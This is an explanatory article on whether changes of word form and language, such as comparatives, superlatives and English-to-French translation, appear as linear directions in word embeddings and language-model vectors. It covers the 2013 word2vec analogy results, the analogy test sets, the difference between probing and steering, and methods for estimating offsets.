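# Linear directions for translation and word inflection in word and language model embeddings

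## What it means for a change of word form or language to be a direction

Because a language model computes with numbers, it represents each word or passage as an embedding, which is a list of numbers, or vector, often several hundred or several thousand entries long. Training adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well, and nobody decides in advance what each one should represent. Yet in many models, the same change of word form or language shifts the vector in a similar way for different words. The shift from *easy* to *easiest* is nearly the same as the shift from *lucky* to *luckiest*, and the shift from *king* to the French *roi* is similar to the shifts for other English-to-French pairs. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues brought this pattern to wide notice in 2013 with word vectors they had trained.

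The linear representation hypothesis is the broader idea that models encode properties such as tense, gender or language as directions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, pointed out that researchers use the phrase in at least three ways, and Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that it names a family of claims. Because one of these claims can be true of a model when another is false, anyone testing the idea on comparatives or translations has to choose which claim to test.

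### Vectors, offsets and directions

A vector of two numbers can be drawn as a point on a graph or as the arrow from the origin to that point. Longer vectors can't be drawn this way, but addition, subtraction and multiplication still work entry by entry. The coordinates below are invented.

| Base form | Comparative | Superlative | Comparative minus base | Superlative minus base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
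| easy (2, 1) | easier (5, 2) | easiest (4, 5) | (3, 1) | (2, 4) |
| lucky (1, 5) | luckier (4, 6) | luckiest (3, 9) | (3, 1) | (2, 4) |

There are two common ways to measure how close two vectors are. Distance comes from Pythagoras: *easy* lies √17 ≈ 4.1 from *lucky* and √20 ≈ 4.5 from *easiest*. Cosine compares only where the arrows point. Multiply the vectors entry by entry and add up the products (this is the dot product, written u · v), then divide by the two lengths:

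cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. It is 0.61 for *easy* and *lucky* and 0.91 for *easy* and *easiest*. The two measures therefore give different answers about which word is closer to *easy*, so anyone testing for the nearest word has to state which measure they use.

An offset is the difference between the vectors of two related words, as in the last two columns. Both superlative offsets are (2, 4), so they are parallel, and the points *easy*, *easiest*, *luckiest* and *lucky* form a parallelogram. The two comparative offsets are also parallel to each other, but they are at a 45-degree angle to the superlative offsets (a cosine of 0.71). Each inflection therefore has its own direction in this toy space. Someone who knew only *lucky* and *luckiest* could calculate the superlative offset from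 them and add it to *easy* to find *easiest*.

A direction is a vector without regard to its length. Suppose *luckiest* were at (4, 11) instead. Its offset from *lucky* would be (3, 6), which is parallel to (2, 4) but 1.5 times as long. The direction would be the same, but adding (3, 6) to *easy* would give (5, 7) and overshoot *easiest*. Definitions also differ on sign. Park and colleagues require every offset to be a positive multiple of the shared direction, whereas the definition of parallel vectors in *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) also allows negative multiples, so a pair whose offset points the opposite way still counts as parallel. That is too loose for inflection, because a vector that turns *easy* into *easiest* should not turn *luckiest* into *lucky*.

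A subspace is the set of all points that can be reached by scaling and adding a few chosen directions. One direction gives a line through the origin, and two give a plane. Learning that some offsets lie in a plane is uninformative when the whole space is a plane, as it is here, but very informative when the space has 4,000 dimensions.

### Three kinds of vector in a model

Older models, such as word2vec and GloVe, produce static embeddings, in which each word has one fixed vector whatever sentence it appears in. *Bank* has the same vector in a sentence about a river as in one about a loan.

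A modern language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it has a vector for each position in the text, called the hidden state. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines the hidden state as the sum of the token's input embedding and everything the processing blocks have added by that layer. Some of those blocks use the preceding text, so a word such as *bank* can have different hidden states after different text.

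To choose the next token, the model scores each token it could produce by taking the dot product of the final hidden state and that token's vector in a second set of vectors, the unembeddings. A token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. If the coordinates in the table are unembeddings and the final hidden state is (0.5, 0.25), then *easy* scores 1.25 and *easiest* scores 3.25. The difference of 2 makes *easiest* e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as *easy*. Park and colleagues, like Marconato and colleagues, use "embedding" for what others call the final hidden state.

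Researchers can compute offsets from any of these vectors. With unembeddings, they subtract the unembedding of *king* from that of *queen*. With hidden states, they might subtract the state after "He is the" from the state after "She is the". These offsets measure different things, so a regularity in one may not appear in the other.

Scores also don't determine angles. If we multiply the second entry of every unembedding by 3 and divide the second entry of every final hidden state by 3, no dot product between them changes, so the model makes the same predictions. The two superlative offsets are still equal, now at (2, 12), but the cosine between the comparative and superlative offsets rises from 0.71 to 0.81. Park and colleagues make this argument for any invertible change of coordinates and conclude that training alone gives no reason to expect ordinary angles to be meaningful. Yao and colleagues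 classify exact parallelism and the dimension of a subspace as properties that every such change preserves, unlike cosines and lengths. Real offsets are only roughly parallel, and how close they are to parallel depends partly on the coordinates used.

### Three strengths of the claim

The strongest version, the constant-offset claim, is that all offsets of a transformation equal one vector, b. For example, adding the same b to any adjective's embedding would give the embedding of its superlative.

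A weaker version lets the offsets vary as long as they all lie in one small subspace. The constant-offset claim implies this version, because if every offset equals b, they all lie on the line through the origin and b, which is a one-dimensional subspace. The reverse is not true. In the stretched *luckiest* example, the offsets (2, 4) and (3, 6) lie on the same line but are not equal.

The most permissive version requires only that some linear map take each word's vector to its counterpart's. A linear map is a matrix, a table of numbers that computes each entry of the new vector as a weighted sum of the entries of the old one. A matrix alone cannot reproduce a constant offset b, because it always sends the zero vector to itself and adding b does not. The general map in Marconato and colleagues multiplies by a matrix and then adds a constant vector, so it includes the constant offset as the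 special case where the matrix leaves the word's vector unchanged and the constant vector is b.

The linear-map claim allows offsets to differ widely from word to word, as a rotation shows. A rotation of the plane by 90 degrees takes (x, y) to (−y, x). It moves *easy* from (2, 1) to (−1, 2), an offset of (−3, 1), and *lucky* from (1, 5) to (−5, 1), an offset of (−6, −4). The cosine between these offsets is 0.61, the same as between the two words themselves. The same rule applies to every word, but the offsets point in as many directions as the words do. In 300 dimensions, a rotation that turns all 150 pairs of coordinates this way scatters its offsets over the entire space, so it satisfies the linear-map claim but neither of the others.

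A rotation confined to a single plane, by contrast, leaves the other 298 coordinates unchanged, so every offset lies in that plane and the small-subspace claim holds. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) describes a similar case, in which models arrange features such as the days of the week in a circle that lies in a low-dimensional subspace but not on a single line.

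The three versions are also not strictly ordered by strength. If the offsets all lie on one line but their lengths follow no linear rule, the small-subspace claim is true and the linear-map claim is false.

A good fit is weaker evidence when the map is more general. A matrix for 300-dimensional vectors has 90,000 adjustable entries, enough to fit almost any 300 word pairs exactly, including random pairs. For this reason, Ethayarajh (2019), in *Rotate King to get Queen*, fitted matrices to a shift instead of directly to word pairs. He averaged the offsets of each relation into one vector, shifted 2,000 random words by it, and then found the rotation (possibly with a reflection) and the unrestricted matrix that best imitated the shift. With GloVe vectors, the plain shift landed nearest the right comparative for 89% of adjectives, and the rotation and the matrix for 87% each. For superlatives,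 the shift and the rotation both reached 91% and the matrix 88%. Over 14 relations, the averages were 78% for the shift, 76% for the rotation and 80% for the matrix.

Ethayarajh showed that rotations and matrices can represent word relations about as well as offsets can. But he built both to copy the offset, so we cannot tell from their scores which kind of rule the vectors follow. He also tested the averages on word pairs that were included in them.

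### Three things "linearly represented" can mean

Park and colleagues distinguish three senses in which a concept can be a direction. The first, discussed so far, is that the offsets of a concept share a direction. The second is measurement, where a linear probe can read the property off the model's vectors. The probe is a list of numbers whose dot product with a vector gives a score, and a cut-off turns the score into a yes or no. The third is intervention, where adding a suitable vector during the computation changes only the intended property of the output, such as its language from English to French. Evidence for one sense is not yet evidence for the other two.

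A probe can separate base forms from superlatives without error even when the offsets between them are not parallel. In the toy space, the probe (4, 1) gives *easy* and *lucky* a score of 9 and *easiest* and *luckiest* a score of 21, so a cut-off at 15 separates the two groups. If *luckiest* moves to (7, −5), its score becomes 23 and the same cut-off still works, but its offset from *lucky* becomes (6, −10), which points largely away from (2, 4).

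Even when the offsets are parallel, the probe does not have to point along them. With *luckiest* back in its place, the angle between the probe (4, 1) and the offset (2, 4) is 49 degrees. The probe works so well because it is perpendicular to the difference between *easy* and *lucky*, so its score does not depend on which of the two adjectives is used. But adding the probe to *easy* gives (6, 2), which is right beside *easier* and well short of *easiest*. The probe would also score *easier* at 22 and misclassify it as a superlative, an error that a test without comparatives would miss. The angle also depends on the coordinates. After the stretch by 3, the offset becomes (2, 12), the probe has to become (4, ⅓) to give the same scores, and the angle between them grows to 76 degrees. This is why Yao and colleagues treat offsets and probes as different kinds of object, even though both are stored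 in the same form.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, draw the same distinction with two features, *cat* and *happy*. The directions that store them need not be perpendicular. Both features can be read exactly if the *cat* probe is perpendicular to the *happy* direction and the *happy* probe is perpendicular to the *cat* direction. They also prove that storing features linearly does not guarantee that they can be read linearly. If only k features are active at a time, the number of dimensions needed grows roughly in proportion to k if any reading method is allowed, but roughly with the square of k if the reading must be linear.

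In trained models too, the direction that best detects a property can be less effective than another at producing it. Sadeghi and Becker studied truthfulness and sentiment in three models, using a range of directions that runs from a probe-like one to the difference between the average hidden states of texts with and without the property. The best probes scored a random text with the property above a random text without it 96 to 98% of the time. For truthfulness, adding the best probe direction to the hidden state moved the models' answers only 21 to 64% as much as adding the difference of averages, when both had the same side effect on unrelated text. For sentiment, the two were about equally effective. Truthfulness and sentiment are properties of whole passages, so these percentages do not carry over to word endings, but they are a good reason to doubt that adding the direction of a probe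 for superlatives would produce superlatives.

A property can be fully readable from the hidden state without affecting the model's answer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a simple example. Suppose the hidden state is a label Z, either 0 or 1, and the two possible answers have scores 0 and Z − 2. Z can be read exactly from the hidden state, but the second score is always negative (−2 or −1), so the model always picks the first answer. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) treats the presence of a readable property and the model's use of it as logically distinct claims, as does *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026).

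Adding a vector can also produce the right answer when that answer can't be read from the model's hidden states. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied 12 tasks, including plurals, past tenses and English-to-Spanish translation. For each task, he subtracted the average hidden state on prompts without worked examples from the average on prompts with them. At the best layer and strength, adding the resulting vector to a prompt without examples produced the right plural 85 to 100% of the time and the right past tense 82 to 98%, depending on the model. He then applied each model's unembeddings to its unaltered hidden states at each layer to test whether the right answer could already be read there. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, adding the vector worked but this test failed, and the reverse happened in 3.

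Those ten cases call for some caution, since unembeddings are fixed rather than trained as a probe for the task, and a small neural network did recover the answer in five of them. The successes are just as easy to overinterpret. Nadaf's vectors did not point toward any recognisable set of answer words, and he takes them to encode an instruction to carry out the task. So a vector that makes a model produce plurals does not prove that the offsets between singulars and plurals are parallel.

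Park and colleagues proved that the three senses coincide under certain conditions, using a special way of measuring angles to link them. Lee and colleagues stress that these proofs cover only the last layer, while most experiments with probes and added vectors use earlier layers.

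## The word-vector results of 2013

The idea that an analogy completes a parallelogram is forty years older than the 2013 word-vector results that made it famous. In *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973) used Nancy Henley's map of 30 mammals, which placed the animals in three dimensions (roughly size, ferocity and humanness) so that the distances between them matched people's ratings of how different they were. For a question such as "rat is to pig as goat is to what?", Rumelhart and Abrahamson computed *pig* − *rat* + *goat*, the fourth corner of the parallelogram, and predicted that people would usually choose the animal nearest to that point. Given four animals to choose from, 35 students ranked the nearest one first 71% of the time. The model does less well when people can answer with any word. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram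 theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) used GloVe vectors and found that closeness to the third word alone predicted people's answers better on average than the parallelogram did, although raters preferred answers that fitted the parallelogram.

### A recurrent network and 8,000 questions

Henley's map came from human judgements. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, looked for parallelograms in vectors that came from text alone. They trained a recurrent neural network to predict the next word in 320 million words of broadcast news. Such a network processes one word at a time and keeps a running summary of the text so far, s(t), which it updates at each word:

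s(t) = f(U w(t) + W s(t−1))

Here w(t) is a list with one entry for each of the 82,000 words in the vocabulary. The entry for the current word is 1 and the rest are 0. Multiplying the matrix U by this list picks out one column of U, which is the word's vector. The function f maps each entry of its input to a value between 0 and 1. Another matrix, V, turns s(t) into a probability for each possible next word. Training adjusts U, W and V to make the words that come next in the text more probable. The input doesn't show that *rougher* is a form of *rough*, or even that the two share letters, because each word is only a position in the list. The columns of U are static embeddings. The rows of V serve as unembeddings, which the analogy test did not use.

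Mikolov and his co-authors built the test by tagging the parts of speech in 267 million words of newspaper text. They took 100 each of the most frequent comparatives, plural nouns, possessive nouns and base-form verbs, and matched each word at random with five others of its kind. Each question gives one complete pair and half of another, as in "good is to better as rough is to what?". Each also appears in reverse ("better is to good as rougher is to what?"), so 100 words with five partners and two orderings make 1,000 questions per relation. There are 8,000 questions in total, covering three adjective relations (base to comparative, base to superlative, and comparative to superlative), two noun relations (plurals and possessives) and three verb relations (pairings of the base form, the past tense and the *-s* form). This is the Microsoft test set, named after the authors' employer at the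 time.

To answer a question, they scaled all vectors to length 1, computed *better* − *good* + *rough*, and took the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result. They applied the same procedure to vectors built from the same text by latent semantic analysis (LSA), an older method that counts which words occur in which documents and compresses the counts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

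| Questions | LSA, 80 entries | LSA, 320 entries | LSA, 640 entries | Recurrent network, 80 entries | Recurrent network, 320 entries | Recurrent network, 640 entries | Several networks combined, 1,600 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 9.2 | 11.3 | 9.6 | 9.3 | 18.2 | 21.0 | 23.9 |
| Nouns | 11.1 | 18.1 | 10.1 | 5.2 | 19.0 | 25.2 | 29.2 |
| Verbs | 17.4 | 20.7 | 13.8 | 30.4 | 45.0 | 54.8 | 62.2 |
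| All | 12.8 | 16.5 | 11.3 | 16.2 | 28.5 | 34.7 | 39.6 |

Random guessing would get a small fraction of one percent of the questions right, so even 20% is far above chance. The network's lead over LSA depended on the size of the vectors. With 80 entries per vector, the network was no better than LSA on adjectives and worse on nouns. From 320 entries up, adjectives were its weakest class, and even the best vectors got three of every four adjective questions wrong.

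Possessives partly explain the low noun score. *Morpho-syntactic Regularities in Continuous Word Representations* (Nicolai, Cherry and Kondrak, 2015) reports that removing them from the test raised the 640-entry vectors' score on nouns from 25.2% to 40.1%. Possessives make up half of the noun questions, so the vectors must have got only about 10% of those right. No similar correction raises the adjective score. The paper's own vectors, trained with a different method (skip-gram, explained below) and on Wikipedia instead of news, scored 18.8% on adjectives.

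For semantic relations, Mikolov and colleagues used a task from the SemEval-2012 competition, in which systems rank word pairs by how well they exemplify a relation. Given *clothing : shirt* as a model pair, the score of *dish : bowl* is the cosine between *shirt* − *clothing* + *dish* and *bowl*. They compared their rankings with the reference rankings by Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for an identical order and about 0 for an unrelated one. Over 69 relations, the network's 1,600-entry vectors averaged 0.275, against 0.149 for LSA and 0.230 for the best earlier system, which a competitor had built for this task. The vectors' agreement with the reference was still weak, but it was above the 0.018 that ACL Wiki's *SemEval-2012 Task 2 (State of the art)* lists for a random ordering.

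### How word2vec learns its vectors

The recurrent network took about eight weeks to train on one processor. Its hidden layer accounted for much of the computation, so *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) proposed two simpler models without it, skip-gram and continuous bag-of-words (CBOW). The software for both is called word2vec.

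Skip-gram learns by predicting the neighbours of a word. Take the text "the exam was easy enough to finish", with *easy* as the current word. The program first draws a window size at random, from 1 to 10 in the original experiments, so that close neighbours enter the training more often than distant ones. If it draws 2, the words to predict are *exam*, *was*, *enough* and *to*. Every word has an input vector v, for when it is the current word, and an output vector v′, for when it is the word to predict. The probability of a neighbour o given the current word i is

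p(o | i) = exp(v′ₒ · vᵢ) / Σ exp(v′ · vᵢ)

where the sum runs over the output vectors of the whole vocabulary. This is the same rule by which a language model turns dot products into probabilities for the next token. The training objective is the average of log p(o | i) over every word in the text and every neighbour in its window.

Training raises this average in small steps. For the pair *easy* and *enough*, a step moves the input vector of *easy* toward the output vector of *enough* and away from the average of all output vectors, weighted by the words' current probabilities. *word2vec Parameter Learning Explained* (Rong, 2014) derives the steps in full. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar steps, so their input vectors end up close together. The objective contains no term for analogies or word forms, so any parallel offsets are a by-product of training.

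The sum in the formula is expensive, because a vocabulary can have between 100,000 and 10 million words. The first word2vec experiments avoided it by arranging the vocabulary as a binary tree and predicting a word as a series of left-or-right choices, about 20 of them for a balanced tree of a million words. Later that year, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, introduced negative sampling, which replaces the prediction with an easier task: telling a real neighbour from a few words drawn at random. For one real neighbour o and random words n, training maximises

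log σ(v′ₒ · vᵢ) + Σ log σ(−v′ₙ · vᵢ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Suppose the dot product with *easy* is 2 for *enough* and −1 for a single random word, *harbour*. The two terms are log 0.88 = −0.13 and log 0.73 = −0.31, which add up to −0.44. Training pushes the total toward 0 by raising the first dot product and lowering the second. When the text is very long, two to five random words per neighbour can be sufficient.

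CBOW reverses skip-gram's prediction. It averages the input vectors of the surrounding words, four on each side in the original experiments, and uses the average to predict the word in the middle. The average doesn't depend on word order, hence the name "bag of words". CBOW is faster because it makes one prediction per position, while skip-gram makes one per neighbour. Training on 783 million words took about a day with CBOW and three days with skip-gram.

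Many later comparisons found CBOW vectors to be worse than skip-gram vectors. *Corrected CBOW Performs as well as Skip-gram* (İrsoy and Benton, 2020) traced most of the difference to an error in how popular software, including the original word2vec code, updated CBOW vectors under negative sampling. With the error corrected, CBOW matched skip-gram. The scores below come from the tree method, so this finding does not show why the two models differ there.

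### The Google test set

The word2vec paper introduced a larger set of questions, the Google test set. It has 8,869 semantic questions of five types, such as capital to country, and 10,675 syntactic questions of nine types. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, counts 1,332 questions on comparatives and 1,122 on superlatives, such as *easy : easiest* and *lucky : luckiest*. All the questions are in English. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever studied translation later in 2013.

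The scoring resembles that of the Microsoft set, with a rule that the words in the question cannot be the answer. Only the exact expected word counts as right, so a synonym is a mistake. Mikolov and colleagues first compared four kinds of model on both sets, using vectors of 640 entries and the 320 million words of news that had trained the recurrent network (percentages again):

| Model | Google, semantic | Google, syntactic | Microsoft |
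|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 9 | 36 | 35 |
| Feedforward network | 23 | 53 | 47 |
| CBOW | 24 | 64 | 61 |
| Skip-gram | 55 | 59 | 56 |

With the same training text and vector size, the simpler models did better on word forms than the network they replaced. But scores also depend heavily on the training set-up. Nicolai and colleagues also trained skip-gram vectors with 640 entries on 320 million words, but their average score across adjectives, nouns and verbs was 38% on the Microsoft questions they used, far below the 56% in the table.

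Accuracy improved most when vector length and the amount of training text increased together. On questions about common words, CBOW vectors with 50 entries improved from 13% to 23% as the text grew from 24 million words to 783 million, while vectors with 600 entries improved from 24% to 50%. The best overall result in the paper came from skip-gram vectors with 1,000 entries trained on 6 billion words, which got 66% of the semantic questions and 65% of the syntactic ones right. CBOW did better on the syntactic questions, at 69%, but got only 57% of the semantic ones right. GloVe vectors trained on 42 billion words later reached 82% on the semantic questions, though only 69% on the syntactic ones, according to ACL Wiki's *Google analogy test set (State of the art)*. The page also notes that countries and capitals make up more than half of the semantic questions, so doing well on capitals inflates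 a model's average.

The word2vec paper did not report comparatives and superlatives separately. Church (2016), in *Word2Vec*, did so for vectors trained on Google News, and found them among the easiest types:

| Question type | Right answer ranked first (%) | Right answer in the top ten (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative | 91 | 98 |
| Plural | 90 | 97 |
| Superlative | 87 | 100 |
| Past tense | 66 | 97 |
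| Opposite (*sure : unsure*) | 43 | 64 |
| Adjective to adverb | 29 | 63 |

The 91% and 87% are far above the 24% that the recurrent network's best vectors scored on the Microsoft adjectives. Both the vectors and the questions differ. Google's questions always go from a base form to its comparative or superlative, whereas half of Microsoft's go in the opposite direction, and a third of its adjective questions link comparatives to superlatives. Nicolai and his co-authors got 18.8% with skip-gram, so a change of training method does not close the gap by itself.

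The Google questions also use few words. Mikolov and his co-authors listed word pairs by hand and then combined them into questions. The number of comparative questions, 1,332, is 37 × 36, which matches each of 37 adjectives with each of the other 36. Likewise, 1,122 is 34 × 33. One unusual adjective therefore affects 72 of the comparative questions, so the 1,332 answers are much weaker evidence than 1,332 independent trials. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which still uses the set, finds only 573 distinct pairs and 905 distinct words in all 19,544 questions.

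Church showed that a solver could exploit this to get 98.7% of the questions right. In 85% of them, the third word alone determines the answer, because it has only one partner anywhere in the set. *Argentina* is an exception, with two partners, *Argentinean* and *peso*. The word2vec vectors were trained without the list of pairs, so such shortcuts do not explain their scores, but they are a reason to distrust small improvements by systems whose designers could see the questions. Church also rewrote 190 analogies from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, in the same open format (audacious is to boldness as sanctimonious is to what?), and the vectors ranked the right word first in 1% of them.

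### Right answers and parallel offsets

Mikolov and colleagues described the regularities in the recurrent network's vectors as constant offsets. But their method assumes such offsets, and neither that paper nor the word2vec paper measured the angles between the offsets of different pairs. A correct answer shows only that no other permitted word had a higher cosine with the predicted point. The correct word can be chosen even when it is some distance from that point if few other words are nearby, and it can be missed even when the offsets nearly match if many are. In one such near miss from the word2vec paper, the vectors were given *big* and *bigger* and completed *small* with *larger*, which is a comparative but of the wrong adjective.

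Another result in the same paper suggests that the offsets agree only roughly. When Mikolov and colleagues averaged the offsets of ten example pairs instead of using one, the accuracy of their best models rose by about 10 percentage points. If all offsets of a relation were equal, averaging them would not change the score. One would expect this gain if each offset had a shared part and a part specific to its pair, since averaging keeps the shared part and cancels much of the rest.

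Neither paper checked how many questions could be answered without an offset. The LSA baseline also used offsets, and random guessing uses no vectors. A baseline with vectors but no offset would answer a question about *rough* with the word closest to *rough*. If the closest word is often the correct answer, in this case *rougher*, a high score is weak evidence that the offsets helped. Linzen proposed baselines of this kind in 2016.

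## Choosing word pairs and estimating a direction, subspace or linear map

The offset between two words reflects both the transformation and the peculiarities of those words. To estimate what the offsets share across pairs, a researcher needs a list of pairs and a formula for combining them. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. For a change of word form, the list of pairs effectively defines the feature, so a poor list can give a poor direction whatever the formula.

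### Lists of word pairs

For English, many researchers start from BATS, the Bigger Analogy Test Set, which Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) introduced in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*. It has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. Ten relations are inflections, including comparatives (*strong : stronger*) and superlatives (*strong : strongest*), ten are derivations such as *life : lifeless*, ten are dictionary relations such as synonyms and opposites, and ten are facts about the world such as capitals.

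Gladkova and colleagues' GloVe vectors scored 80.4% on the Google questions but only 28.5% on the BATS questions. Much of the drop comes from the mix of relations in BATS. In *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016) report that GloVe vectors trained on the same text scored 60% on the BATS inflections, but 10% on derivations and 11% on dictionary relations. The average BATS score is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on comparatives, which are inflections.

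Words that belong to more than one part of speech can make a list of pairs less consistent. The Google set includes *walk : walks*, which can be a verb and its *-s* form or a noun and its plural. A static embedding gives *walks* one vector for both uses, so the offset mixes the two transformations. Gladkova and colleagues reduced this problem in their inflections and derivations by dropping every word that WordNet, a large lexical database, lists under more than one part of speech. They then took the 50 most frequent remaining pairs. They did not filter the semantic relations this way, because WordNet lists even *dog* and *cat* as verbs, and a filtered list of animals would consist mostly of rare words like *aardvark*.

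Words with several senses cause similar trouble. Drozd and colleagues point out that *queen* appears in many contexts where *king* does not, because Queen is also a band. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, note that *king : queen* could equally illustrate a change from k-words to q-words, or a step down in a deck of cards. Only the other pairs in the list show which change is meant. If they include *man : woman* and *actor : actress*, the average keeps the gender change and dilutes the others.

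Some words have several correct counterparts. BATS lists both *mammal* and *canine* as correct categories for *dog*, which makes scoring fairer but doesn't determine which word to use when computing an offset. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) kept only the first listed answer in *Analogies minus analogy test*. This problem is more common in translation. In one experiment, Park and colleagues took word pairs from word2word, a public collection of bilingual word lists for 3,564 language pairs, and kept only those in which each word was the other's top-ranked translation.

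Averaging over more pairs does not remove a second consistent difference between the two columns of a list, such as frequency. If the superlatives are mostly rarer than their base forms, the offsets share a change from common to rare as well as a change of form. Park and colleagues estimated a frequency direction from 32 pairs of common and uncommon synonyms, such as *bad : terrible*. Measured with ordinary angles, it overlapped strongly with many directions that should have been independent of it, though the overlap was much smaller with their causal inner product. Capitalisation can also change along with language, as in *April : avril* from their English-to-French list. Their capitalisation direction overlapped with every language direction they tested except French to Spanish, and they suggest that French to Spanish is the exception because the two languages have similar rules for capitals.

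Every pair also has to be in the same order, since a reversed pair cancels a correct one in the average. Comparatives and translations have a natural order. *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read* (Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues, 2015) uses 15 relations with between 58 and 3,583 pairs each, and excludes symmetric relations such as synonymy, in which either word could come first.

### Words that are single tokens

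Subtracting one word's unembedding from another's requires one vector per word. Language models have an unembedding for each token, but their tokenizers split many words into several tokens. For example, LLaMA-2 splits *princess* into "prin" and "cess", so it has no unembedding for the whole word.

Park and colleagues used only words that are single tokens in LLaMA-2. This left 19 comparative and 9 superlative pairs of the 50 that BATS lists for each relation. Their English-to-French list, generated with ChatGPT-4, has 46 pairs. Tokenizers tend to keep frequent words whole, so the remaining pairs are not a random sample. The paper's example pairs for the two adjective relations, *bad : worse* and *bad : worst*, are both irregular. A direction estimated from nine common superlatives might not fit a rarer, regular one such as *luckiest*.

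Some surviving tokens are also pieces of other words. The French words *bas* ("low" or "down") and *est* ("east", but also "is") are single tokens, and LLaMA-2 also uses them to begin *basil*, *basalt*, *estuary* and *estrogen*. Each token has only one unembedding, which training adjusts to suit all these uses. Park and colleagues report that this adds a lot of noise, and they had no remedy for it. Words with the same spelling in both languages, such as *table*, are unusable because the English and French words share one unembedding, so their offset is zero.

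A list of word pairs made for one model may not suit another. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), 81% of the test items had a two-token answer under Gemma 3's tokenizer, compared with 72% under Llama 3.1's. Anyone comparing models on the same words can use only words that are single tokens in all of them, which leaves even fewer pairs.

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) collected the tokens a model was likely to produce after contexts that usually precede a verb, such as "I don't want to". It then used Claude to identify each verb's base form and build pairs for the *-s* form, the *-ing* form, the past tense and the French translation. This method gave over 300 pairs in all, but it may miss rare tokens and did not cover adjectives.

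A more radical solution is to drop the restriction to single-token words. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (Valois, Souza and colleagues, 2024) found that such words make up less than 1% of the entries in a multilingual WordNet for most of the models examined. The paper represents a word as an ordered sequence of token vectors, because averaging the vectors would lose their order. For example, Gemma 2 builds *admit* from "ad" and "mit", and the Spanish *mitad* ("half") from the same two tokens reversed, so the two words would get the same average.

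Researchers can also use hidden states, which a model computes for any text. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) averages each gendered word's vector over 6,000 contexts before subtracting, and Nguyen and Leng use pairs of whole prompts. Neither method needs single-token words, but the findings concern hidden states rather than unembeddings.

### The mean offset

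If xᵢ is the vector of the i-th base word and yᵢ the vector of its counterpart, the offset is dᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢ and the mean offset of n pairs is

b̂ = (1/n) Σ dᵢ

For the offsets (0.1, 1.0), (−0.1, 0.9) and (0.3, 1.1), the mean is (0.1, 1.0). No other constant vector predicts the counterparts with a smaller total squared error, a result that Im and Li (2025) prove in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*. The reason is that, for any vector v,

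Σ |dᵢ − v|² = Σ |dᵢ − b̂|² + n |b̂ − v|²

Only the last term depends on v, and it is zero when v is the mean. In the example, the remaining error is 0.1.

In a simplified case, averaging offsets quickly brings out the direction they share. Suppose every offset has length 1 and is the sum of a part common to all offsets and a part of its own, the separate parts are perpendicular to one another and to the shared part, and any two offsets have a cosine of 0.3. A single offset then has a cosine of only 0.55 with the shared direction, while the mean of 9 offsets reaches 0.89, the mean of 19 reaches 0.94 and the mean of 46 reaches 0.98. Under these assumptions, nine superlative pairs are enough for a usable estimate, and using more than about 50 pairs improves it little.

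The results of Drozd and colleagues are consistent with this. On the BATS inflections, replacing the offset of one pair with the mean offset of 48 pairs raised accuracy from 60% to 69% with GloVe vectors and from 61% to 70% with skip-gram vectors. In a separate test on Russian noun cases, accuracy levelled off at about 50 pairs.

The mean offset does not depend on how the words are paired, because the mean of the differences equals the difference of the means. If we mistakenly pair *easy* with *luckiest* and *lucky* with *easiest*, both offsets change but their mean stays the same. For the same reason, *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) can compute such a vector from two unpaired sets of examples. Because a mean offset exists for any two lists of words, evidence of a regular transformation has to come from how well the individual offsets agree with the mean.

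Longer offsets have more influence on the mean. To give every pair equal weight, one can divide each offset by its length before adding:

u ∝ Σ dᵢ / |dᵢ|

Fournier and colleagues show that no other direction has a higher total cosine with the offsets. Nguyen and Leng derive the same formula from a statistical model, the von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve for directions, with those near a central direction the most probable. The formula gives the central direction that makes the observed offsets most probable. In the example, it differs from the direction of the mean by less than one degree. Unlike the mean, it gives no length. The lengths of the word vectors also affect the result. Vylomova and colleagues found that scaling word2vec vectors to length 1 before subtracting improved their results for most relations.

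### The leading directions of the offsets

The mean gives one direction even when the offsets vary along several. To find a subspace, researchers stack the offsets as the rows of a matrix D and compute its singular value decomposition, D = U S Vᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on. The first is the unit vector v with the largest possible value of

Σ (dᵢ · v)²

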